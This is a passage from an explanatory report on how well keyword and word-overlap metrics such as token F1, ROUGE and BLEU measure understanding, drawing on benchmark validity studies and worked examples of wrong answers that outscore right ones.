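Scoring is the inference from a trainee's answer to a number that represents its quality. It assumes that the keyword list contains the terms a correct answer needs, that the program finds those terms in whatever form they appear, and that answers containing more of them are better. A second expert can test the list by independently writing another for comparison, and someone can check the program's matches by hand.

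The assumption that more terms make a better answer is the most doubtful in the chain. Suppose the list for "How does a refrigerator cool its contents?" is "refrigerant", "compressor", "condenser", "expansion valve" and "evaporator". A trainee who names all five scores 1.0, even if they write that the refrigerant absorbs heat in the condenser and releases it in the evaporator, which would warm the food. To find out how often this happens, the college needs experienced technicians to grade a sample of answers without seeing the keyword scores, and then to count the false passes and false fails.

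Adding up terms also lets success on one part of an answer make up for failure on another. In an explanation of a refrigerator, naming the parts correctly cannot make up for reversing the flow of heat. Messick noticed a similar problem in one of Kane's examples, a test for placing students in remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions behind the test, but not whether strength in some algebra skills should offset weakness in others.

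Generalisation is the inference from a trainee's score on these 20 questions to the score the trainee would get on all the questions the college might have set. It assumes that the 20 questions cover the subject and that there are enough of them for luck to average out. To check this, the college can compare the questions with a syllabus and see whether trainees rank similarly on two halves of the test. Generalising from an overlap metric also assumes that the choice of reference or keyword list makes little difference, although a second reference more than doubled the brine answer's F1. The college can test this assumption by rescoring the same answers against lists or references written by several experts.

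The next step is extrapolation from written answers to work on real refrigerators. The college assumes that trainees who can write the terms can also reason with the mechanism. To check this, it could give them a faulty machine to diagnose and compare the results with their test scores. It could also give the test to experienced technicians, who should score higher than beginners. A technician who wrote "it boils off inside and dumps the heat round the back" would be right but score 0. If many technicians answered like that and scored below the beginners, the college would have strong evidence against the score's validity.

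The implications step, which leads to the decision, assumes that 0.80 separates trainees who are ready to work alone from those who are not, and that the benefits of deciding this way outweigh the harm from its mistakes. Supervisors could check this by letting trainees on both sides of the pass mark make supervised repairs. The evidence required also depends on how the scores are used. If the college used them only to choose topics for revision, a mistake might waste an hour of teaching.

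Evidence for one inference cannot make up for a failure in another. If the scoring step fails, a larger and better-sampled set of questions only helps the college estimate its trainees' vocabulary more precisely.

### What the score should and should not track

A keyword score meant to reflect understanding should rise and fall with expert marks. Such agreement between measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence. The score should also not follow length, fluency or a liking for formal vocabulary. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other things like these.

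Cronbach and Meehl show how a test's correlations with relevant and irrelevant measures can put rough limits on how much of its variance reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Their example is a supposed test of creativity. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a creative task, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60², or 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%.

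A keyword score that correlated at 0.40 with length and 0.60 with expert marks would get the same lower and upper limits, but neither would be secure. The lower limit would be too high if keywords also swayed the experts. The upper limit holds only if length is unrelated to understanding, and people with more knowledge often have more to write.

A better check looks at answers that received the same expert mark, and finds out whether the longer ones still get higher keyword scores. The partial correlation estimates this. Write K for the keyword score, L for length and E for the expert mark, and r for the correlation between any two of them:

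partial r(K, L) = [r(K, L) − r(K, E) × r(L, E)] / √[(1 − r(K, E)²)(1 − r(L, E)²)]

Suppose that length correlates at 0.40 with the keyword score and at 0.50 with expert marks. If the keyword score correlates at 0.80 with expert marks, the partial correlation between length and keyword score, controlling for expert marks, has a numerator of 0.40 − (0.50 × 0.80), which is 0. The keyword score then rises with length only to the extent that better answers are longer. If the keyword score correlates at 0.30 with expert marks, the partial correlation is 0.30, and length is affecting the score in some other way.

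An experiment can give clearer evidence of validity than a correlation. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching for intelligence tests. A rise in a pupil's score after coaching supports the test's validity if the pupil's intellectual work at school also improves, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure. A teacher could check a keyword score in a similar way by telling half a class to use as many technical terms as possible. Experts who did not know about the instruction would then mark the answers. If that half's keyword scores rose but its expert marks did not change, the keyword score would be a poor measure of understanding.

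### What makers of AI tests check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims about what the scores mean. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, used a language model to screen likely candidates, and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that qualified. Two reviewers separately coded a sample of 46 papers. Their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below are approximate.

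| Scoring method | Benchmarks using it at least partly | Benchmarks using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match, with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Language-model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Token F1 fits the description of a soft match, but the review gives no separate figure for it or for ROUGE. The 81.3% figure also does not show how many benchmarks compare words in free text, because benchmarks also use exact match for multiple-choice and numerical answers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems scored by exact match, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

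Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. For the rest, readers have little basis for judging whether one model's lead over another would hold on a new set of questions. Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks.

Many benchmarks also reuse existing material, though the review is inconsistent about how many. In its recommendations, 38.2% reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams. In its results section, 38.2% use human exams and other existing sources, and a separate 42.6% use data from earlier benchmarks. Reuse is a particular risk with overlap metrics because an exam's model answer may be meant to guide a human marker, who can recognise a good answer in other words.

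Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers define what they are measuring, control for unrelated skills, justify the choice of metric and analyse errors. For a keyword score, the error analysis could be as simple as reading a hundred low-scoring answers and counting how many are correct.

Alaa and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that makers of medical benchmarks should prioritize construct validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran convergent and discriminant checks across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality each was supposed to measure, then compared how each pair ranked the models.

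Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same score format often resembled each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same quality. They compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) in three formats: multiple choice, free text scored by exact match, and free text graded by a language model. A shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared quality (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they divided the formats only into model-graded and other, the format coefficient was 0.526 and the effect of shared quality disappeared.

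They did not test token F1 or keyword lists, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between similar metrics as convergent evidence. Token F1 and ROUGE-L agreed on the false answer about road salt only because both counted the same five words.

Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.25 on four benchmarks that scored free text by exact match, against 0.74 on ten others. HELM had shown the models sample answers before each question and Desai and colleagues had not, so the models probably laid out their answers differently. Such differences can change a word-match score even though they are irrelevant to understanding. The averages are rough, however, because only three models appeared in both studies.

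Desai and colleagues also offer a test for benchmarks that may be measuring the wrong thing. They subtract a benchmark's average correlation with its own group from its average absolute correlation with a suspected rival group. Accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by a difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The makers of a keyword-scored test could do the same calculation, using measures of length and style as the rival group.

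Desai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in such comparisons between whole benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, and in the study's data the rankings barely distinguished knowledge from reasoning. A keyword score could therefore rank models in much the same order as experts do because stronger models write more like the reference, even if the score is often wrong about individual answers. To rule that out, researchers have to compare the score with expert grades answer by answer.

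## How closely do overlap scores follow correctness?

Researchers compare overlap scores with correctness at two levels. For single answers, they check whether correct answers score higher than wrong ones. For whole systems, they average each model's scores over a test and check whether the averages rank the models correctly. An exam that people pass or fail needs each answer to be scored accurately, while a developer choosing between two models only needs the ranking to be right.

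An overlap metric can follow correctness well for individual answers without doing so for model averages, and vice versa. Errors caused by chance differences in wording mostly cancel out when a model's scores are averaged, but errors caused by the model's style do not. If a model always writes long answers and the metric lowers each score by 0.2 for length, the model's average will be 0.2 too low however many questions the test has.

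### Short answers to general questions

Token recall had its best results in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, the 2023 study that proposed it for models that reply in full sentences. The researchers gave four language models 100 questions from each of three general-knowledge collections, along with Wikipedia passages that included the one with the answer. Two graduate students judged each response and agreed on 92% of them, and another student decided the rest. The students marked 961 of the 1,200 responses as correct.

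| Score | Mean for correct responses | Mean for incorrect responses | Rank correlation with the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as grader | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Token recall graded almost as well as GPT-4, the strongest grader in the study, and costs almost nothing to run. Token recall's mean scores for correct and incorrect responses differ by 0.62, about twice the standard deviation within each group. For F1 the difference is 0.35, about one standard deviation. F1 was mostly too harsh, giving 448 of the 961 correct responses a score of 0.3 or less, usually because they contained more than the reference answer.

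The rank correlations understate how well the graded scores did. The students judged each response as either 1 or 0, and 80% of responses were correct. A metric that gave every response a different score therefore could not correlate with their judgements above 0.69, even if it scored every correct response above every incorrect one. GPT-4's verdicts were also 1 or 0, so this limit did not apply to them.

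These results may not carry over to technical explanations, because the reference answers were so short, averaging about two words in two of the collections and eleven in the third. For a question about the theatre where a certain composer is a resident artist, the reference is "Ars Nova Theater", and a response that contains those three words is very likely to be right. But a response can contain most of the words in a 48-word explanation, the average length in TechQA, and still combine them into a false claim. The students could also see the reference while judging, which may have made them more willing to accept responses that resembled it.

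The researchers did not correlate rankings because four models were too few for a meaningful test. Their results on the Natural Questions collection show how much a ranking can depend on the overlap metric. The comparison includes FiD, an older program trained to give short answers in the style of the references.

| System | Token F1 (%) | Token recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
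| Alpaca | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

Llama-2 comes last by F1 and first by recall, on the same responses. An F1 of 9.8% would suggest that it knew almost nothing.

### Students' answers to science questions

Overlap scores followed correctness less closely on school science. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, used 996 answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers with official correctness labels. They measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The false answer about road salt and its reference share five of their seven distinct words, so the Jaccard index is 5/7, or 0.71.

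If no word occurs twice in either text, the Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is the token F1 score. This value rises whenever F1 rises, so the two metrics rank any set of such answers in the same order. Zhao and Li's results are therefore a good guide to how token F1 would have performed.

The methods were compared by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. If two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.3 and two incorrect ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the pass mark, and unlike the rank correlation, it can reach 1 when each judgement is either 1 or 0.

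| Method | AUC | Pairs in which the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.585 | 41.5% |
| Similarity weighted towards rarer words (TF-IDF) | 0.710 | 29.0% |
| Word overlap (Jaccard) | 0.741 | 25.9% |
| Length and overlap measures combined | 0.756 | 24.4% |
| Language models with a scoring guide | 0.872 to 0.909 | 9.1% to 12.8% |

Word overlap gives some indication of correctness, and on these answers it is more than a proxy for length. But it scores the wrong answer above the right one in about a quarter of pairs. Three language models did much better when asked to score each answer on five qualities, including whether it covered the necessary concepts and related them correctly.

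An AUC of 0.741 still leads to many wrong grades once someone sets a pass mark. Zhao and Li's error counts imply that about 250 of the 996 answers were officially correct. Word overlap graded 69.4% of the answers correctly at the pass mark they chose. Marking every answer wrong would have graded about 75% correctly, though such a test would be useless. The published figures imply roughly the following counts.

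| | Officially correct | Officially incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by word overlap | 170 | 225 |
| Failed by word overlap | 80 | 521 |

More than half of the passes are therefore false passes, and about a third of the correct answers are false fails. A higher pass mark would reduce the false passes but fail more of the correct answers. Some of the false passes may also be less serious, because the official labels include a category for partly correct answers, which probably count as incorrect here. Zhao and Li used the labels that came with the collection and did not have teachers mark the answers again.

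### Ranking models on astronomy problems

Lama, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, tested overlap metrics at the level of whole models. They gave 14 models 204 text-only problems from the American astronomy olympiad, which ask for derivations, calculations and explanations. GPT-5 compared each answer with the official solution and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. The models differed widely in ability, with average scores from 0.02 to 0.71. Lama and colleagues then correlated those averages with each model's average on four automatic metrics.

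| Metric | Correlation with judged correctness across 14 models |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.68 |
| Whole-answer embedding similarity | 0.66 |
| BERTScore | −0.11 |
| BLEU | −0.60 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L both measure shared wording, but ROUGE-L correlates positively with correctness and BLEU correlates negatively. Models that answer astronomy questions more accurately tend to get lower BLEU scores, though the differences are tiny, with all the averages between 0.011 and 0.023. Answer length may be one cause, because BLEU penalizes surplus words and stronger models may show more of their working.

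The correlation for ROUGE-L is uncertain. With 14 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.89, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models are closely related. The correlation also depends on including very weak models. Ten of the models answered only the text problems, so their published averages are directly comparable. The correlation between ROUGE-L and judged correctness is 0.59 across these ten and 0.09 across the best five of them, though five models are too few to prove anything. The two measures can also rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Llama 3.1 70B has a higher ROUGE-L than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.206 against 0.191), but GPT-5 gave it a correctness score of 0.26 and gave Claude 0.68.

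The study had no human graders, so "correctness" here means GPT-5's judgment. As a check, Lama and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescore the answers from five of the stronger models.

| Model | GPT-5's average | Claude's average | Answers given the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.708 | 0.694 | 87% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.654 | 0.669 | 88% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.431 | 0.532 | 62% |
| AstroSage 70B | 0.333 | 0.363 | 87% |
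| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.328 | 0.488 | 61% |

The judges agreed on which two models were best. Lower in the ranking, they disagreed about almost 40% of the answers from two models, and Claude's scores put GPT-OSS 20B well ahead of AstroSage, while GPT-5's put them level. These disagreements are too small to change the broad contrast between strong and weak models, but they leave the order in the middle of the table uncertain. If an overlap metric ranks those middle models differently from a judge, the error may be the judge's.

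### Expert checks in law and business

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* used human experts to check a language-model judge, not an overlap metric. A lawyer, with help from two students who looked up every legal source cited, scored 323 answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores or the models' names. The lawyer's score was within one point of the judge's for 83% of answers, and the rank correlation between their orderings of the 15 models was 0.88.

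The judge's scores were less reliable than its ranking. It scored answers about half a point lower than the legal team did, and it rated 8.8% of them as useful to a practising lawyer, compared with the team's 41.8%. A law firm could have relied on the judge to choose which model to buy, but the judge's scores would have misled it about whether to use any model at all.

The same study has the clearest example of the difference between ranking models and scoring single answers. The researchers scored answers to 350 questions with two automatic methods, both based on language models. One checked each answer against a list of ideas from the reference, and the other rated its factual consistency with the reference. The rank correlation between the methods was 0.97 for the order of the models but only 0.56 for single answers. The methods often disagreed about single answers, so their close agreement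 on the order of the models doesn't make them interchangeable.

The study reports one metric that compares texts without a judge, the embedding-based BERTScore. It barely varied, with all 15 models scoring between 0.699 and 0.717. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B both scored 0.712, but language models rated their factual correctness at 0.447 and 0.340, respectively.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) compared BLEU and ROUGE scores with specialists' marks for six models' answers to long questions about management decisions in Europe. Thirty-two of the questions had a reference answer written by an expert. For individual answers, the specialists' marks had an average correlation of 0.37 with ROUGE and 0.27 with BLEU.

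Both figures are low, but two experts' marks for the same answer also correlated at only 0.29 across the whole test. No metric can correlate strongly with marks that depend heavily on who gave them. The experts were also marking quality, which included clarity and practicality as well as sound facts and reasoning, so an answer could lose marks without containing a mistake.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE | Experts' average (1 to 5) |
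|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.7 | 0.43 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.78 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 0.36 | 3.10 |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the metrics agree weakly with experts on single answers and that this agreement does not extend to how the models are ranked. That is a little harsh, since the averages in the table give a correlation of about 0.8 between ROUGE and the experts' marks. Most of that correlation comes from Mistral Large, which is last on every measure. The metrics could identify it as the weakest model but were little help in choosing among the rest. ROUGE gives the same 0.41 to three models whose expert marks range from 3.30 to 3.78, and BLEU gives its highest score to the model the experts ranked third.

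### How answer length moves F1

A change in instructions can alter a model's F1 more than a large difference in ability would. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about people's daily lives, with the answers to be found in long chat histories. They changed only the instructions for answering.

| Instructions | Token F1 (%) |
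|---|---|
| From an earlier paper on a memory system | 18.7 |
| From the paper that introduced the test | 36.1 |
| A request for terse answers | 52.9 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole difference to wordiness. They do not report how many answers were correct under each set of instructions, so some of the gain could come from more correct answers. But length alone could explain it. By the formula 2/(1 + k) for padded answers, an F1 of 0.529 corresponds to a response about 2.8 times as long as the reference, and 0.187 to one about 9.7 times as long. With a two-word reference, the shorter response would be five or six words and the longer one about nineteen, the length of an ordinary sentence.

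The same padding lowers F1 much less when the reference is long. Adding 17 words to a perfect two-word answer reduces its F1 from 1.0 to 0.19, while adding them to a perfect 48-word answer reduces it only to 0.85. The effect depends on the ratio of response length to reference length, so the large length effects in general-knowledge tests should be smaller in technical tests with long references, unless the responses grow in proportion.

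Length is hard to correct for because it may be related to ability. In the Colombian law study, average answer length ranged from 72 to 150 words across the 15 models, and its rank correlation with factual correctness was 0.78. The researchers attribute this to stronger models writing more and including more correct content, although a grader that credits each correct claim may also favour long answers. If the stronger models do write more, token F1 will tend to penalise them when the references are short, while recall will tend to favour them. Recall would also favour a weak model that had learned to pad its answers.

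In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent difference between models was due to length. They had five small models answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit and compared the answers with the replies people had posted. The study shows whether a metric can distinguish an answer to the question from an answer to a different question, and one model from another. It cannot show whether a metric follows correctness, because these are opinion questions with no correct answer.

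The overlap metrics scored real answers higher than mismatched ones, which was the easier test. ROUGE-L averaged between 0.17 and 0.22 for the models' real answers, and about 0.12 when the researchers paired each question with an answer to a different question. Differences between models were smaller. On BLEU-1, no two models differed by as much as 0.14 standard deviations.

BERTScore precision seemed to do better, with a largest difference of 0.63 standard deviations. But its ranking of the models followed answer length almost exactly, from shortest to longest. When Krishnappa and colleagues removed the part of the score that answer length could predict, the largest difference fell to 0.09. They did not report the same correction for BLEU or ROUGE. ROUGE-L probably needs it too, since the two models with the highest average scores also gave the shortest answers, averaging 12 and 15 words,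 while the other three averaged 27 to 33.

### How large a gap the scores can show

Overlap scores rank systems best when the systems differ widely in quality. ROUGE-L tracked judged correctness across astronomy models that ranged from very poor to fairly good, but not among the better ones. In the business domain, it identified the weakest of six models. The small models in *RECOM* were hard to tell apart by any method, including three language-model judges, so the problem there may not lie with the overlap metrics.

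The general-knowledge results show why small gaps are difficult. Correct responses had an average F1 of 0.45 and incorrect ones 0.10. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly and writes like the models in that study, its expected average is therefore:

average F1 = 0.45p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.35p

A model that gets 80% of the questions right should average 0.38, and one that gets 70% right should average 0.345, so a ten-point gap in correctness produces a gap of 0.035 in the average score. On token recall, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.062.

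A test needs many questions to detect a gap this small. Scores for individual responses in that study had a standard deviation of about 0.36 on F1 and 0.39 on recall. The table shows roughly how many questions are needed for a ten-point gap in correctness to be twice its standard error, assuming the two models' answers are independent.

| Scored by | Expected gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
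| Human judgement | 0.10 | 130 |
| Token recall | 0.062 | 320 |
| Token F1 | 0.035 | 840 |

A test maker could accept this trade, because overlap scores take so little computation that grading 840 questions is hardly more work than grading 130. But the calculation assumes that the two models write in the same way. The change of instructions in Chen and colleagues' experiment moved F1 by 0.34. By the formula above, a model would gain that much by going from almost no correct answers to almost all correct. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different tests, but a style effect a tenth as large would be enough to hide a ten-point gap in correctness or create a false one. Adding questions would not remove this error, and would make a wrong ranking look more certain.

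The effect of subject is less clear. Agreement was best on general knowledge and weaker in science and business, but the studies also used different metrics, reference lengths and judges. The general-knowledge study had the shortest references, so its better agreement may be due more to length than to subject. Separating the two effects would require technical questions with short answers, such as a part name or a measured value, and general questions that need long explanations.

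None of these studies compared token F1 or keyword recall with experts' marks for long technical explanations, where people rely on the vocabulary argument most. The closest evidence is Zhao and Li's on students' answers in school science, where a wrong answer outscored a right one in about a quarter of pairs. Language models can use a field's vocabulary whether or not they are right, so their wrong answers should be harder to detect by word overlap.

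## How can an answer earn marks for vocabulary without understanding?

A technical explanation uses terms and states how they relate, such as which part drives another, whether something happens, how much, and in what order. Overlap metrics give marks mainly for the terms. A person or model that has learned a subject's vocabulary can therefore score well with a false answer, such as "salt raises water's freezing point", or with an answer that makes no claim.

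### Wrong answers made of the right words

An answer can reverse a relation while using the same words as the reference. Suppose a question asks how the gears in a hand winch multiply a person's strength, and the reference is "The small gear drives the large gear". The response "The large gear drives the small gear" describes a winch that makes the job harder, but it has the same tokens as the reference, so its token F1 is 1.0. The correct response "The large gear is driven by the small gear" scores only 0.67, because "is", "driven" and "by" are not in the reference.

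Negation usually depends on one short word. If the reference is "A transformer does not work on steady direct current" and the response is the same sentence without "not", the response has seven of the reference's eight tokens and an F1 of 14/15, or 0.93. The correct response "It needs alternating current" shares only "current" with the reference and has an F1 of 0.17. Keyword recall for the wrong response will probably be 1.0, since few people would put "not" on a list of technical terms. If a response instead adds "not" to a positive reference, token recall stays at 1.0.

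Token F1 also gives a number or unit the same weight as any other token. Against the reference "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level", a response that changes "Celsius" to "Fahrenheit" scores 0.89, as does one that changes 100 to 101 or to 1,000. The correct response "212 degrees Fahrenheit at sea level" scores 0.53.

F1 ignores word order, so it does not penalize an answer that lists steps in the wrong order, even though following them can be dangerous. For example, if the reference is "Switch off the power, remove the cover, then test the wires", the response "Remove the cover, test the wires, then switch off the power" has the same eight tokens and scores 1.0. The correct response "Before you test the wires, switch off the power and remove the cover" scores 0.78.

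An answer can earn marks by listing the right terms without saying how they relate. Suppose the reference is "Plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar and oxygen". The response "plants light carbon dioxide water sugar oxygen" has a token F1 of 0.70, and gets full marks for keyword recall if the keyword list contains only those terms. Someone who thought that plants use light to turn sugar and oxygen into carbon dioxide and water could write the same response. The correct response "Leaves make glucose from CO2 and H2O, powered by sunshine, and give off O2" has an F1 of 0.15, because the only word it shares with the reference is "and".

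The table compares the wrong and right responses on F1 and on the two metrics that take some account of word order.

| Fault in the wrong response | F1, wrong / right | ROUGE-L, wrong / right | BLEU-2, wrong / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed relation | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.33 | 0.87 / 0.44 |
| Missing "not" | 0.93 / 0.17 | 0.93 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0 |
| Wrong unit | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.31 |
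| Steps in the wrong order | 1.00 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.56 |
| List of terms | 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.17 / 0 |

The wrong response scores higher than the right one in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception is ROUGE-L on the order of steps, where the right response scores 0.06 higher. Exact match gives all ten responses 0, so it rejects the right answers along with the wrong ones. A right answer that copied the reference would score 1.0 on every metric, so these examples show that a wrong answer can outscore a right one, but not how often this happens.

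Hedging works differently because the response contains the right answer. Ding, Riordan and colleagues give the example of a student who doesn't know what pandas eat and writes "banana bamboo carrots grass". If the reference is "bamboo", token recall is 1.0. Token F1 penalizes the extra words, but at 2 × 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.4, it is still higher than the 0.25 the student would average by picking one of the four at random.

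Listing all n one-word candidates earns an F1 of 2/(n + 1), while a random guess among them earns 1/n on average, so the list does better whenever there is more than one candidate. With four candidates, a single answer has a higher expected score than the list only if the student is more than 40% sure of it. With two candidates, the threshold is about 67%. Exact match does not reward listing, because any list of candidates scores 0.

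### Why a better count does not help

Any score that ignores word order, such as token F1 or token recall, gives the two sentences about the winch the same mark, regardless of the wording or number of references. Both sentences therefore pass or both fail, wherever the pass mark is set. Since one is true of the winch and the other is false, one of them is graded wrongly.

Giving some words more weight can catch particular errors. Extra weight on "not" would lower the score of the false answer about transformers. But if the reference were "A transformer needs alternating current", the extra weight would also lower the score of the correct answer "A transformer will not work without alternating current".

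BLEU and ROUGE-L can distinguish the two winch sentences, but they give higher scores to answers that follow the reference's word order. English can express the same relation in several orders, so the passive sentence about the gears, which is correct, scores below the reversed one on both metrics.

### "Tip A" and "tip B"

These faults also appear in published tests. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a question from ROPES, a reading test about causes and effects. A passage says that tip A from a personal trainer involves lifting weights and tip B does not, and the question asks which tip would not make the muscles bigger. The reference answer is "tip B". A program answered "tip A" and received an F1 of 0.66, although a human judge gave the answer 1 out of 5, the lowest mark.

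That figure is odd, because the two answers seem to share one token of two, which would give an F1 of 0.5. The SQuAD normalisation rules explain it. They remove "a" as an article, so "tip A" becomes "tip" while "tip B" becomes "tip b". The response then has one token, the reference has two, and they share one:

F1 = 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67

This matches the published 0.66, allowing for rounding down. The script raised the score by deleting the only token that made the answer wrong. The same rule can produce a perfect score. Another ROPES question has the reference "test A", which normalises to "test", so the response "test" would pass exact match without choosing between the tests.

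ROPES questions usually offer two candidates with similar names, so a wrong answer often shares words with the right one. Chen and colleagues rated 500 of a program's answers to such questions, excluding exact matches with the reference. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with F1 and 0.45 with BERTScore, which compares embeddings. BERTScore may have done worse because "tip A" and "tip B" appear in similar sentences, which could give them similar embeddings.

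Chen and colleagues also compared two tests in which programs wrote free-form answers. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ratings on NarrativeQA, whose questions are about the plots of books and films. The correlation fell to 0.57 on a set of questions about everyday situations, where the reference answers copy less from the passage. METEOR, a metric that gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, had the highest correlation on both tests, at 0.75 and 0.64. This suggests that some of ROUGE-L's errors came from correct answers that were worded differently from the reference.

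### Right answers that fail

One NarrativeQA question asks who comes to pick up a package. The reference is "drug dealers", and a program answered "two men". The passage says that two men, who are drug dealers, come for it, so the human judge gave the answer 5 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L score was 0. A dictionary of synonyms would not help, because "two men" and "drug dealers" refer to the same people only in this story.

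In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) count a response as equivalent to the reference if it means the same or improves on it. If the reference is "1990", then "March 1990" counts as equivalent, provided the month is right, but "1990" does not count when the reference is "March 1990", because it omits the month. F1 is 0.67 in both cases because it is symmetrical.

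Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements of programs' answers to SQuAD questions and used them to examine F1. One fault they identify is that F1 gives a "false impression of graduality". A score of 0.93 suggests a nearly correct answer, but the transformer answer with that score was wrong.

Another fault is that F1 doesn't depend on the question. Suppose the reference is "left valve" and the response is "valve". That response is good enough if the question was whether the valve or the pipe is leaking, but useless if it was which of two valves is leaking. F1 is again 0.67 in both cases. Bulian and colleagues trained a small language model on their judgements, and its predictions of equivalence matched people's judgements significantly better than F1 did.

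Judging whether an answer is equivalent to a reference does not help when a question has several valid methods. For example, a question asks how to find the height of a building, and the reference is "Measure its shadow and compare it with the shadow of a stick of known height". A student writes "Drop a ball from the roof and time its fall". That method also works, but the answer's F1 is 0.19, and a careful human judge would also have to say that the two answers mean different things. The test maker can add references for other methods, but only for those that someone has thought of.

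An answer's score also depends on who wrote the reference. Suppose a textbook author explains why an electric kettle switches itself off: "Steam heats a bimetallic strip, which bends and opens the circuit". A repair technician answers, "The steam bends a little metal strip and that cuts the power", which is right but has an F1 of 0.44. A student who has read the textbook writes, "Steam heats the bimetallic strip, which straightens and closes the circuit". This answer has an F1 of 0.78, although it is wrong about both the strip and the circuit.

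If the technician had written the reference instead, the technician's wording would score 1.0 and the textbook author's 0.44. The change in scores is construct-irrelevant variance, because neither person's knowledge has changed, and adding questions will not average it out if the same author writes all the references. The same could happen when a language model writes the references, since models that phrase things similarly would score higher on every question.

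### Writing for the scorer

The wrong answers so far could all have been honest mistakes, but people who know how a program scores them can also write to raise their score. The makers of essay-scoring programs have studied this since at least 2001. Most of the research concerns e-rater, a program that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses in exams such as the GRE, for admission to graduate school. e-rater measures features such as length, rare words and grammatical errors, then combines them using weights fitted to human marks. It doesn't compare the essay with a reference answer, but like a keyword count, it scores things that usually accompany good work.

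In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing specialists, linguists and software experts to submit essays that the essay-scoring program e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. NCTE, an American association of English teachers, summarizes the main results in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement opposing machine scoring. Human readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater came within one point of the readers on 65%. E-rater gave the top score of 6 to some essays that repeated whole paragraphs, which people marked very low. ETS then added a check for repetition that sends such essays to human raters (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014, *Stumping e-rater*).

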